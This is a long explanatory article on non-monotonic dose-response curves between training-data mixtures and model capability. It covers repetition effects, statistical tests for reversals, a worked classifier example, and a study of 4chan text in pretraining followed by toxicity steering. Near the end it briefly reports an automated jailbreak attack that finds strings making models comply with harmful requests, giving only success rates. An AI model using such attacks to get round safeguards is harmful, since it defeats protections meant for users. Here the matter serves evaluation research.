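# Non-monotonic dose-response curves between training data mixture and model capability

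## What a dose-response curve means for training data

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on clean web text plus increasing amounts of text from the forum 4chan, then shifted each model's internal activations to make its output less toxic. The remaining toxicity fell as 4chan's share of the training data rose to about 10%, then increased at higher shares.

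A dose-response curve plots a measured property of a trained model (the response) against the amount of one kind of training data (the dose). The response can be the model's accuracy on a test, the strength of an internal circuit, the rate of some behaviour, or the model's loss, which is the penalty for giving low probability to the text that comes next (so lower is better). A curve is non-monotonic if it changes direction at least once as the dose grows. Developers often expect the response to move steadily in one direction, but a straight line drawn between two tested doses will misrepresent a non-monotonic curve.

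### Training on a mixture

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in its training text. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning comes afterwards, is much shorter, and uses examples that developers pick to teach a particular skill or manner.

Developers choose how much pretraining text to draw from each of many sources. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines a data mixture as a list of sampling weights, one per source, that add up to one. A weight of 0.1 on code means each draw has a 10% chance of being code. The weights can stay fixed for the whole run or change between stages.

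*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-scale example, the German-English model Soofi S. In the first phase of training, the mixture was 50.3% English web text, 14.6% code, 7.2% German and 6.0% mathematics, with academic, reasoning and instruction text making up the rest. German rose to 15.3% in the second phase. The whole run took about 27 trillion tokens and 253,000 GPU-hours, so repeating it twenty times to test other weights was impractical.

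Developers rely on proxy runs, which are small or short training runs that stand in for the large one, and sometimes on mixture laws, which are formulas that predict loss from each data type's share of the mixture. The simplest experiment is a data ablation, which compares a model trained with a data type to one trained without it or with less of it. An ablation gives only two points on the dose-response curve, which is too few to show its shape.

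Pooling many ablations does not necessarily help. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) compared fine-tuning mixtures in which each source was either present or absent. For a task whose own data was left out of the mixture, it plotted accuracy against the number of sources included. The slope of this "dose" curve was almost equal to the average effect of the individual sources, so a gentle upward slope could result from several sources that help and one that does serious damage.

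### Share, distinct data and repetitions

"How much" data can mean its share of training tokens, the number of distinct examples or tokens, or the number of times the model sees each one. Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of medical text and gives it a 10% share. A run of 1 billion tokens includes 100 million medical tokens, so the model sees the collection once. A run of 10 billion tokens includes 1 billion medical tokens, so the model sees the collection ten times, even though the share and the amount of distinct data are the same.

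Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, write the relation as

r = h × D_total / D_target

where r is the number of repetitions, h the share, D_total the length of the run in tokens and D_target the number of distinct tokens of the scarce kind. In more than 2,000 training runs, mostly on a limited stock of German mixed with plentiful English, they found that the onset of overfitting (loss on unseen German starting to rise) depended on r, however the run arrived at it. The same share could be safe with a large German collection and harmful with a small one. With 50 million German tokens, the share needed for the best result was 9.5% for a model of 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one of 539 million. That looks like a large disagreement. But the runs lasted about 100 tokens per parameter, so both shares work out at roughly 20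 repetitions.

This makes proxy runs unreliable, because a proxy with a sixteenth of the tokens and the same share of scarce data repeats that data a sixteenth as often. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured the resulting error with about 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, mixed with web text. For their largest model, a single sweep at the smallest budget missed the best share of web text by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they also cut the Wikipedia collection to a sixteenth, so that the proxy repeated it as often as the target run would, the error fell to 0.10.

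*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of distinct data and the number of repetitions separately. The distinct data equalled a fortieth, a twentieth or a tenth of the run and was repeated one to seven times, with web text filling the remainder. A 10% share could therefore mean one pass over a tenth, two over a twentieth or four over a fortieth. For mathematics, the loss was lowest at around five repetitions, almost regardless of how much distinct text there was. The best number of repetitions also depended on model size. It fell with size when every model got the same number of tokens, and rose when larger models got proportionally more. A dose is hard to use unless the length of the run and the size of the model are also given.

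### What else changes with the dose

In a fixed-total design, more of one data type means less of another. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, point out that statisticians call this a mixture experiment, the kind food scientists run on recipes. More flour means less of something else, and a taste test cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The same increase also removes a larger fraction of the other data when the share is already high. Going from a 10% share to 20% removes a ninth of everything else, while going from 80% to 90% removes half of it. This difference alone can bend a curve near the top of its range.

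*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) trained a model that handles images and text on 7,200 prompts in every condition, with specially constructed tasks making up none, a third, two thirds or all of them. Accuracy on ordinary image questions was 54.8%, 51.9%, 52.2% and 41.9%, respectively. At the two middle doses, the constructed tasks may have done harm, or the model may just have lacked the ordinary practice they replaced, and the results can't distinguish the two. The result at the full dose suggests harm, because the model scored 50.9% before any of this training. Missing practice might leave a model at its starting accuracy, but it should not lower that accuracy by nine points.

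Real mixtures have the same problem. The Soofi team raised the share of German data partly by cutting synthetic web text and code instruction data relative to the recipe of Nemotron 3 Nano, a model with an identical architecture. Comparing the two models therefore tests the whole recipe and cannot isolate the effect of the German share.

An added-data design keeps the rest of the data constant and adds the new type to it. Li and colleagues added 4chan text this way so that no bad effect could come from a loss of clean data. But this also increases total training, in their case from 20.1 billion tokens with no 4chan text to 25.7 billion at the highest dose, or about 28% more. A benefit might therefore come from the extra training more than from the type of text added. A comparison run with the same number of additional clean tokens would separate the two effects. Longer training on fresh text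 usually helps steadily, though, so it explains a steady improvement better than a curve that changes direction.

### Shapes, and which of them are surprising

A few names cover most of the curves researchers report.

- A monotonic curve only ever rises or only ever falls, though it may have flat stretches.
- A saturating curve is a monotonic one that moves quickly at first and then levels off. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), benchmark scores improved steadily from a 10% share of synthetic text up to a broad plateau between 60% and 80%.
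- A threshold curve stays flat up to a critical dose and then rises quickly. It need not be non-monotonic, but a researcher whose doses all lie below the threshold will conclude that the data does nothing.
- A U-shaped curve falls to a low point at an intermediate dose and rises again.
- A peaked curve, or inverted U, does the opposite. A U in loss is a peak in capability, since low loss is good.

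The vocabulary comes from toxicology, where the rule that "the dose makes the poison" lets regulators test high doses and infer that lower ones do less. *Hormones and endocrine-disrupting chemicals* (Vandenberg et al., 2012), a review of chemicals that interfere with hormones, challenged this rule. It called a curve non-monotonic when its slope changes sign within the range of doses examined. It collected hundreds of examples and concluded that in such cases high doses cannot predict the effects of low ones. *Assessing dose–response relationships for endocrine disrupting chemicals (EDCs)* (Zoeller and Vandenberg, 2015) describes the intense debate that followed over whether the examples were real and whether they mattered for regulation.

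Some reversals should be expected with training data, because the total is fixed and each source has diminishing returns. Suppose a mixture has two sources, and each of two skills grows as the square root of its own source's share. Each skill always improves with more of its own source, but their average peaks at an even split, where it is 0.71, compared with 0.5 at either extreme. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) reports a trade-off that could produce such a peak. As the share of broader training text in a reinforcement-learning run rose from 0 to 5%, loss on unseen text of that kind improved while coding accuracy declined. A score that averages the two may peak at a share somewhere in between, depending on how it weights them.

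A reversal in the skill that the data is supposed to teach, such as more German making a model worse at German, is different. It usually happens because two processes overlap. Vitamins are a familiar example from toxicology, since too little causes deficiency and too much is poisonous. Li and colleagues work out the equivalent for repeated text in a simplified regression model. Each further pass over the text reduces the error from knowledge the model has not yet acquired, but increases the error from noise it has fitted. Both errors change monotonically, but their sum has a minimum at the point where the next pass would add more error from noise than it removes through new knowledge.

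Zoeller and Vandenberg object to demanding a mechanism before accepting a non-monotonic result, since nobody demands one for a monotonic result and finding it can take decades. That seems right about accepting the observation. But without a mechanism, there is little reason to expect the turning point to be the same for a larger model or another dataset.

### What it takes to establish a reversal

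Showing that a curve changes direction takes at least three doses, because the response at a middle dose has to be higher or lower than the responses on both sides. Toxicologists ask for more. *Non-monotonic dose-response relationships and endocrine disruptors* (Lagarde, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2015) requires an untreated control plus at least three dose levels, and Zoeller and Vandenberg consider even three treatment doses too few to judge a curve's shape.

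The next requirement is to repeat each training run with different random seeds. A seed is the number that starts the random generator, which sets the model's initial weights and the order of the data. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures seed noise by training several models on the same configuration, averaging each one's scores over its last few checkpoints, and taking the standard deviation across models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds for 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, even when only the initial weights differed. The usual error bars reflect only the sampling variance that comes from having a finite number of test questions, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found the variance between identical training runs to be roughly twice as large.

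The four accuracies in *Same Reward, Different Skills* are 54.8, 51.9, 52.2 and 41.9. The curve changes direction twice only because of a 0.3-point rise in the middle, which is too small to support a theory. With 4,239 test questions, the sampling error on each figure is about 0.8 points.

A turn in a dose-response curve is credible only if the scores on both sides differ from the score at the turning point by more than run-to-run variation. For a U-shaped curve, the low and high doses must both score clearly above the bottom. If single runs have a standard deviation of half a point and each dose gets two seeds, the difference between two doses also has a standard error of half a point, so gaps under about one point are weak evidence. Choosing the turning point after seeing the scores makes it easier to mistake noise for a turn. If the true curve is flat and a researcher tries six doses,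 noise will put the highest score at one of the four interior doses two times out of three. Rerunning the apparent best dose and the competing doses with new seeds corrects for this.

An experiment can show that a data type works without showing the shape of its dose-response curve. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* includes a grid of 72 runs, with gains of about five points, while changing the seed moved the score by less than half a point. Those runs compare no synthetic text with a 50% share, so they don't show whether 80% is better or worse than 60%.

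Toxicology gives some idea of how many reported reversals survive this sort of scrutiny. *Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses* (More, Benford and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Food Safety Authority, discusses a commissioned review that applied six checks to apparent reversals. These included whether chance variation around a flat or monotonic curve could explain the pattern, and whether the pattern depended on one outlying dose group. Of 179 animal data sets, 10 passed all six checks. In most of the others, a single outlying dose group probably explained the apparent reversal.

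A common shortcut for detecting a reversal is to fit a quadratic and check whether the squared term is significant. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, shows why this is weak proof. Every quadratic has a turning point, so one fitted to a curve that merely levels off will often rise and then fall. For example, y = log(x) never falls, but the quadratic that best fits it over doses spread evenly from 0 to 100% peaks at a dose of 80%. The published version, *Two Lines* (2018), notes that the false-positive rate reaches 100% in some scenarios. According to Simonsohn, an earlier and more careful test from Lind and Mehlum's *With or Without U?* has the same problem, because it is valid only if the true relationship is quadratic.

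Simonsohn instead fits one straight line to the low doses and a separate one to the high doses, without forcing them to meet. A U shape requires the two slopes to have opposite signs and each to be statistically significant. The choice of where to split the doses matters, and Simonsohn's procedure sets the break to strengthen the weaker line. The standard errors must also allow for noise that differs between doses. A reader found a case where the original version, which did not do this, gave false positives about 20% of the time.

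Few training sweeps have enough runs to give two such lines much power. Li and colleagues trained twelve models, with two seeds at each of six doses of forum text, which leaves about six models per line. For sweeps of that size, it is probably a better use of compute to compare the turning point directly with a dose on either side, using new seeds. A quadratic is still somewhat useful once the reversal is well established. In the repetition experiments, it gave an estimate of where the minimum lay between whole numbers of passes.

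## A simple classifier whose curve can be calculated

If a classifier is simple enough, one can calculate its whole dose-response curve without seed noise. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* for a classifier that learns a single number. They studied out-of-distribution data, which is training data from a different source than the data the classifier will face in use, and found that the same source can help in small amounts and harm in large ones.

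### The model

In this example, a clinic wants to sort patients into healthy and ill by one blood reading. Healthy readings follow a bell curve centred on −μ and ill ones a bell curve centred on +μ, both with standard deviation σ. The two groups are equally common, so the best rule is to call a patient ill when the reading is above 0, but the clinic does not know this. It has n labelled readings, the target data, and borrows m more from another clinic whose instrument reads too high by Δ. Nobody has noticed the fault, so the classifier treats all n + m readings alike.

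The classifier is Fisher's linear discriminant, which in one dimension averages the readings in each class and puts its threshold halfway between the two averages. This is an added-data design, with m as the dose.

Two things can go wrong with the threshold. It varies from sample to sample, because the averages come from a limited number of readings. Each class has (n+m)/2 readings, so each class average has variance 2σ²/(n+m), and the midpoint of two independent averages has half of that, σ²/(n+m). The threshold is also off on average. The borrowed readings have their midpoint at Δ and make up a fraction m/(n+m) of the data, which pulls the expected threshold from 0 to mΔ/(n+m). The mean squared error of the threshold is the sum of the variance and the square of this bias:

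MSE = σ²/(n+m) + (mΔ/(n+m))²

The variance term only falls as m grows, and the bias term only rises. To see which wins, take the slope with respect to m:

slope = −σ²/(n+m)² + 2nmΔ²/(n+m)³

At m = 0 the second part is zero, so the error starts by falling whatever the size of the shift. A little borrowed data causes a little bias, and the square of a small bias is negligible. The slope reaches zero when σ²(n+m) = 2nmΔ², which gives

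m* = nσ²/(2nΔ² − σ²)

This is positive only if Δ is greater than σ/√(2n). If the shift is smaller, the error keeps falling as the clinic adds data.

### A worked example

In this example, n = 100, σ = 10, Δ = 1.6 and μ = 5. The last column of the table gives the classifier's error rate on target patients.

| Borrowed readings (m) | Variance | Squared bias | Mean squared error | Patients misclassified |
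|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 30.94% |
| 24 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 30.93% |
| 64 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 30.94% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.14 | 30.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 2.12 | 2.21 | 31.05% |
| no limit | 0.00 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 31.08% |

The threshold is most accurate with about 24 borrowed readings, or 19.5% of the training set. By 64, it is no more accurate than with none. A data ablation comparing m = 0 with m = 100 would lead the clinic to discard all the borrowed readings, while one comparing m = 0 with m = 24 would encourage it to look for more.

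Some curves fall and then rise partway back, but stay below their starting error. The error starts at σ²/n and approaches Δ² as m grows, so it ends no higher than it started if Δ is at most σ/√n. When Δ is between σ/√(2n) and σ/√n, the curve therefore turns upward, but borrowing any number of readings still gives a lower error than borrowing none. In the example, that range is 0.71 to 1. With Δ = 0.9, the error falls from 1.00 to 0.69 at about 161 borrowed readings and then rises towards 0.81.

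The formula also limits how deep the dip can be. The lowest error is below the starting error by a fraction σ²/(4nΔ²), which is just under 10% in the worked example. This fraction is less than a quarter for any curve that ends with a higher error than it started with. Once Δ is larger than about σ, even a single borrowed reading raises the error, so in practice the curve only rises.

All of the benefit comes from having more data. The same number of extra readings from the clinic's own patients would reduce the variance just as much and add no bias. If the total is fixed at N readings and a share h of them is borrowed, the error is σ²/N + h²Δ², which has no dip.

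The formula for the misclassification rate in the main text of De Silva and colleagues holds only for σ = 1, so substituting μ = 5 and Δ = 1.6 directly gives an incorrect error rate, below one in a million, at m = 0. They explain in their appendix that μ and Δ must first be divided by σ, which gives the figures in the table. The caption to their plot gives the minimum as 28 borrowed readings, while the formula gives 24, but the curve is so flat there that the difference hardly matters.

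The classes overlap so much that even the best threshold misclassifies 30.85% of patients, and small errors in the threshold barely change that rate. The dip in misclassification is about a hundredth of a percentage point, too small for any ordinary test set to detect. The calculation proves that a reversal can happen, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

### Tests with neural networks

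De Silva and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in image classifiers, using three convolutional networks, the smallest with 120,000 parameters. In each test they fixed a small target set, usually 100 images, and added growing numbers of images from another source. They repeated the main experiments ten times with different random seeds.

One test trained a classifier to tell birds from cats in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and the added images were birds and cats rotated by a fixed angle. Adding slightly rotated images lowered the error steadily. At larger angles the error fell and then rose, and at 60 and 135 degrees it was higher with 20 added images per target image than with fewer. On a frog-and-horse task, lightly blurred images helped throughout, but heavily blurred images produced a similar reversal. Large rotations also produced reversals on MNIST,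 a set of handwritten digits.

Adding images from a different task, rather than distorted copies, could also lower the error before raising it. The team split CIFAR-10 into five two-way tasks and tried all 20 ways of adding one task's images to another's. In one pairing, a network learning to tell birds from cats also saw ships and trucks, with ships labelled as birds and trucks as cats. Even then, the error dipped before it rose. The team highlights three pairings with clear reversals, but these don't show how common reversals are. On PACS, which has the same objects in several visual styles, adding sketches first helped and then hurt the recognition of photographs. DomainNet, a similar but larger collection, gave comparable curves.

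The curve did not reverse for CINIC-10, a dataset that combines CIFAR-10 images with shrunken pictures from ImageNet, another photograph collection. Adding the ImageNet pictures lowered the error on CIFAR-10 images throughout, though more slowly than adding CIFAR-10 images did. This fits the calculation, in which the error keeps falling if the shift is small enough.

More target data made the dips shallower, and at the largest target sets they were no longer visible. This is probably because, in the formula, the dip's depth relative to the starting error is inversely proportional to n. With 1,000 target readings in the clinic example, it is under 1%. The depth never reaches zero, but in an experiment the curve would appear only to rise.

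The usual remedies did not prevent the damage when the network could not tell the sources apart. On birds and cats with added ships and trucks, random cropping and flipping lowered the error overall, as did pretraining on 14,000 other pictures of birds and cats, but the error still rose as the share of ships and trucks grew. Tuning the training settings for each dose on a clean validation set, which a developer who does not know which images are foreign would not have, did not stop the rise either.

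### Weighting the sources

Knowing which examples are foreign changes the result. In the pooled classifier, a source's influence grows with its number of examples, and this is what causes the rise. If the clinic can weight the two sources separately, the best weighting gives a squared error of

1 / ( n/σ² + 1/(Δ² + σ²/m) )

which only falls as m grows. In the worked example it goes from 1.00 to 0.72, where pooling would take it to 2.56. The networks behaved similarly. When De Silva and colleagues searched for the best weight at each dose, added images no longer raised the error. The best weight on the target images was very close to 1 but never exactly 1, so even very different images were of some slight use. The method requires a label for the source of every example and a clean validation set for choosing the weight, and the team presents it only as a proof of concept.

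Weighting the sources also may not work in very large networks. Song, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning*, analysed linear models with more parameters than training examples. Such a model can fit both sources exactly, and then the weights make no difference, because zero error multiplied by any weight is still zero. The weights did matter in the image experiments, perhaps because the training loss came near zero without reaching it.

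### Why the standard bound misses the reversal

Before these results, the best-known theory of learning from two sources was a bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For pooled training, it guarantees with high probability that the target error is no more than the sum of three terms:

- the error of the best available classifier on the target data;
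- a complexity term, which shrinks roughly as 1/√(n+m);
- a mismatch penalty, 2 × m/(n+m) × (d/2 + λ), where d measures how different the inputs from the two sources are and λ is the combined error of the best single classifier for both.

The bound describes a similar trade-off, but its mismatch penalty is proportional to the share of foreign data, while the true penalty on the threshold is proportional to the square of that share. The bound therefore overstates the harm at small doses, where the dip should be. The λ term adds to the overstatement because it is large whenever the classes overlap, even if the two sources are identical. In the clinic example, λ is 0.617 with no shift and 0.618 with Δ = 1.6, so almost none of this penalty comes from the faulty instrument.

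At 95% confidence, the bound on the error rate is about 2.5 with no borrowed readings and about 1.5 with unlimited ones. Neither value is informative, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The true error is also higher with unlimited borrowed readings than with none, even though the bound is lower.

Ben-David and colleagues wanted the bound to guide how sources are weighted, and it did that quite well. On Amazon product reviews, where λ is small, the weights that minimised an approximate version of the bound also gave low test error. But some of their advice depends on the shape of the penalty. They conclude that a developer with enough target data (about 3,130 examples in one illustration) should ignore even an infinite amount of data from elsewhere. In the clinic example, by contrast, correctly weighted foreign data always helps a little.

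A source does harm if the error with it is higher than the error without it, and comparing upper bounds on the two errors cannot establish that. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made this argument in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics* and calculated the error precisely for linear regression with many inputs. They found a non-monotonic curve before De Silva and colleagues, who believed theirs was the first.

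Their regression has three regimes, which depend on the squared distance between the true coefficients of the two sources. If this distance is no more than the error of a model trained on target data alone, any amount of foreign data helps. At larger distances, foreign data helps only up to a certain amount, and beyond a second distance limit it never helps. The clinic example follows the same rule, since σ²/n is the error from target data alone and Δ² is the squared distance. The two models are rather different but share a boundary, which is good evidence that the account isn't limited to one-dimensional thresholds.

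Yang and colleagues also turned the result into a procedure that adds foreign data in steps and stops when performance drops. In 15 text-classification cases, it cut computation by 65% with no loss of accuracy. The published version, *Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotics for Quantifying Heterogeneous Transfers* (Yang et al., 2025), proves that reducing the foreign data when the mismatch is large achieves the best possible rate of learning.

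### Real data mixed with synthetic data

Synthetic data is a natural case of a shifted source, because a model can generate plenty of it but it is slightly wrong. *Beyond Real Data* (Shidani, Farghly and colleagues, 2025) derives a U-shaped curve for synthetic data in a more flexible kind of regression. It treats the supply of synthetic data as unlimited and models its effect as a pull towards the generator's answers. The best ratio of synthetic to real examples depends on how far the generator is from the truth, and with a perfect generator, more synthetic data is always better. The paper also reports the predicted pattern on CIFAR-10 and on brain scans from patients with multiple sclerosis.

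In their model, the best number of synthetic examples grows roughly as the three-quarter power of the number of real ones. In the clinic example, the best number of borrowed readings instead levels off near σ²/(2Δ²). In both cases the best share falls as real data accumulates, so a share chosen when real data was scarce will later be too high. The regression result is less certain than an exact calculation because it comes from minimising an upper bound, although the error in a simulation was lowest near the predicted point.

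In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Li and Zou (2026) studied a model that trains on each example once, in random order, with a fixed share of synthetic labels. As the data grows, its error falls only to a floor proportional to the square of the synthetic share times the squared mismatch, which is the bias term from the clinic example. The floor disappears if the model trains on all the synthetic data first and the real data afterwards, because the later training removes the early bias. Order doesn't matter for the clinic's classifier because it only takes averages.

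Song and colleagues found that, in some models with more parameters than examples, adding any amount of foreign data hurts if the signal is weak compared with the noise. If the signal is stronger, adding foreign data helps as long as the mismatch is small enough relative to the signal.

In all these models, the second source gives somewhat wrong answers. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, considered two sources with the same correct answers but different inputs. An auxiliary example can then help more than a target example if it covers cases that are rare in the target data. Mixing the sources makes the error fall faster than it would with either source alone, but only if the sources differ enough in coverage and the amount of auxiliary data grows at the right rate relative to the target data. The best possible learner never does worse with more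 data in this setting, since it can ignore data that does not help.

They tested this on a language model with 81.5 million parameters. The target data was about 4 to 20 million tokens of text from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and the auxiliary data was a mixture of six other kinds of text. When the auxiliary data grew as the 1.25 power of the target data, loss on StackExchange fell faster than with either source alone. Powers of 0.75 and 1.75 gave no noticeable advantage. The experiment supports the theory's claim that a favourable range exists, but not its prediction that the range lies below a power of 1.

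### From one threshold to a language model

The clinic's classifier has one threshold for everybody, so every faulty reading shifts the decision for every patient. A language model can often identify the source of a text from cues such as forum slang or German spelling, and a large enough model can learn to continue each kind of text differently. In fine-tuning, a prompt cue that brings out a behaviour the model otherwise doesn't show is called a trigger. The bias term shrinks as the model separates its sources more cleanly, but the classifier can't be used to predict how cleanly a language model will separate them.

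The dip also shrinks quickly as the number of target examples grows, and the image networks learned from 30 to 100 such examples in most tests. Ordinary English is never scarce in a pretraining run, so this mechanism should have little effect on it. The mechanism is more plausible for a small language, a rare skill, or a short fine-tuning run.

The classifier's curve can turn only once, from falling to rising, so it cannot produce a threshold curve. And because the dip comes from a growing total, the model does not explain why a middle share would be best when the total is fixed and both sources have plenty of distinct text. That result needs another cause, such as auxiliary text that covers what the target text lacks.

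## Pretraining runs that vary the share of one kind of text

Researchers study how a language model responds to a growing share of unusual text by pretraining the same model several times with different mixtures. In the 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues, the same data gave a rising curve before the models were treated and a U-shaped curve afterward.

### Toxic text before and after treatment

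Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, an open model with roughly a billion parameters, on mixtures of 4chan text and C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The token totals imply that the highest share was nearer 22%, but this doesn't affect the shape of the curve. They went that high only to make sure the best share fell inside the range, and they don't recommend using that much 4chan text.

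Each model then continued 3,000 prompts from Toxigen, a set of harmless and toxic statements about demographic groups, and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to draw out toxic continuations. Perspective API, a widely used automatic rater, scored the toxicity of the results from 0 to 100.

Without steering, the models became more toxic as the 4chan share rose to 20%, but steering changed this pattern. Steering acts on attention heads, the model components that carry information from one position in the text to another. It picks the heads whose activations best separate toxic from harmless text and shifts those activations away from the toxic side while the model writes. Li and colleagues steered 30 heads and varied the size of the shift. The table compares models with no 4chan text to models with a 10% share. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary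 web text, which shows how much steering reduces general ability.

| Steering | Toxigen, 0% | Toxigen, 10% | Real Toxicity Prompts, 0% | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

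Even above the 10% share, where steering worked best, the steered models stayed less toxic on Toxigen than the steered clean models.

The team also tried two kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

| 4chan share | DPO, Toxigen | DPO, Real Toxicity Prompts | SFT, Toxigen | SFT, Real Toxicity Prompts |
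|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 28.0 |
| 5% | 33.9 | 19.9 | 38.4 | 26.2 |
| 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 37.6 | 25.8 |
| 15% | 26.9 | 13.2 | 37.5 | 25.8 |
| 20% | 29.3 | 16.0 | 38.2 | 26.4 |

After DPO, toxicity fell by almost a third on Toxigen and by more than half on Real Toxicity Prompts before rising again. A line through the first three doses would not have predicted the rise. The SFT curves had the same shape but were much flatter. The Toxigen score varied by less than two points over the whole range, and its final rise was under one point.

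By contrast, the untreated models' ability to recognise toxic text improved steadily as the dose increased, and their average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks was 51% or 52% at every dose.

Li and colleagues built on *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), which found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas. Developers therefore faced a trade-off between a less toxic model and a more capable one. The 4chan results suggest that if a developer plans to steer or fine-tune the model anyway, including some toxic text could make it both less toxic and more capable.

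### Why more toxic text might make toxicity easier to remove

The proposed explanation starts from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is anything the network represents, such as the topic of a text or whether it is toxic, and each one corresponds to a direction in activation space. With more directions than dimensions, they can't all be at right angles, so some overlap, and shifting the activations along one direction also changes the features that overlap with it.

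Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

where each v is a direction of length one. An entanglement of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others. At 0.8, moving one unit along it also moves the network 0.8 units along some other feature's direction.

One team tested how entanglement depends on the amount of data in a very small transformer, the type of network that language models use. Its training data came from three artificial sources, each producing four distinct sequences. The network therefore had to represent 12 features in four dimensions, which forces at least one pair to overlap by 0.43 or more. The team varied how much less data one source supplied than the other two, and trained ten networks on each dataset. When the rare source supplied very little, its features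 were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards that of the common features, about 0.8.

By analogy, a model that has read almost no toxic text may represent toxicity along a direction it mostly uses for something else. Steering against that direction then disrupts the other use too. With more toxic examples, the model represents toxicity along a more separate direction, which makes it easier to suppress.

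This explains why the curve falls but not why it rises again, since entanglement in the toy experiment only decreases. There must be a second cause for the rise, and the obvious candidate is that the untreated model also becomes more toxic as the dose grows. The DPO scores fit this fairly well. Untreated toxicity on Toxigen rose by about four points for every five points of 4chan share up to 10%. DPO left 94% of that toxicity in place with no 4chan text and 55% at a 10% share. If untreated toxicity kept rising at the same rate, DPO left 50% at a 15% share and 51% at 20%. On those figures, DPO works as well at 20% as at 15%, and the final score rises only because there is more toxicity to remove. Li and colleagues instead take the rise as a sign that too much toxic text can make toxicity harder to steer. Comparing treated and untreated scores at every dose would help decide between these explanations.

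The evidence for better separation in Olmo-1B itself comes from probes, which are simple linear classifiers trained on a network's activations. Probes that sorted toxic from harmless Toxigen statements were about one percentage point more accurate, on average, in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none. More attention heads also had highly accurate probes, which matters more because steering uses only the best heads. Steering worked better at 10% than at 25%, but the probe results compare only the two ends of the range, 0% and 25%, so they can't show whether separation also peaks in between.

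The loss figures also fit the explanation poorly. If toxicity has a cleaner direction at a 10% share, steering along it should do less damage. But strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 at that share, to 3.23, and by 0.28 in the clean model. At a loss of 3.23, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 25 equally likely tokens, compared with 14 before steering. The loss may rise more at the 10% share because the same nominal strength produces a larger shift when the direction is more distinct.

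### How well the toxic-text result holds up

The same steering strength raises loss by different amounts in the two sets of models, so comparing them at similar loss is fairer. On Toxigen, the 4chan models are still much less toxic. Weak steering brings them to 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, while strong steering brings the clean models only to 19.8 at a loss of 2.88. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the 4chan models' advantage is small and disappears with stronger steering. They reach 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and the clean models reach 13.3 at 2.88. The team fitted its analysis probes to Toxigen statements. If it found the steering directions the same way, that may partly explain the difference between the two benchmarks.

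The fall in toxicity between 0 and 10% is large enough that two seeds are probably enough to establish it. The later rise is less certain. On Toxigen, the DPO score rose by 2.5 points between 15% and 20%. If each score averages two runs, that is at least two standard errors only if the standard deviation across single runs is 1.2 points or less, and Li and colleagues don't report the spread across seeds for this series. The curves for steering, DPO and SFT are similar, but they all start from the same few pretrained models, so they don't independently confirm the rise. If the 20% models happened to be bad ones, all the curves would bend upwards.

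Another weakness is that the total number of training tokens grew with the share of 4chan text. Li and colleagues controlled for this only on MMLU, a four-option general knowledge test, by comparing models after equal numbers of tokens. Accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% at a 20% share, then dropped to 31.4% at 25%. A moderate share therefore did not hurt general knowledge, but the toxicity comparisons did not control for total tokens.

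Another test used an automated attack that searches for text strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the model trained with 10% 4chan text. The sampling error on that difference is about five percentage points, so this is weak evidence that the 4chan text helped.

These results come from one small model design and one forum. Li and colleagues say developers should find their own best share by experiment, which seems right. If the optimum depends on when the model develops a distinct direction for toxicity, it probably depends on the number of toxic examples as well as their share. At a 10% share, a training run of trillions of tokens would include far more 4chan text than any of these models were trained on.

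### Code helps some skills and hurts others

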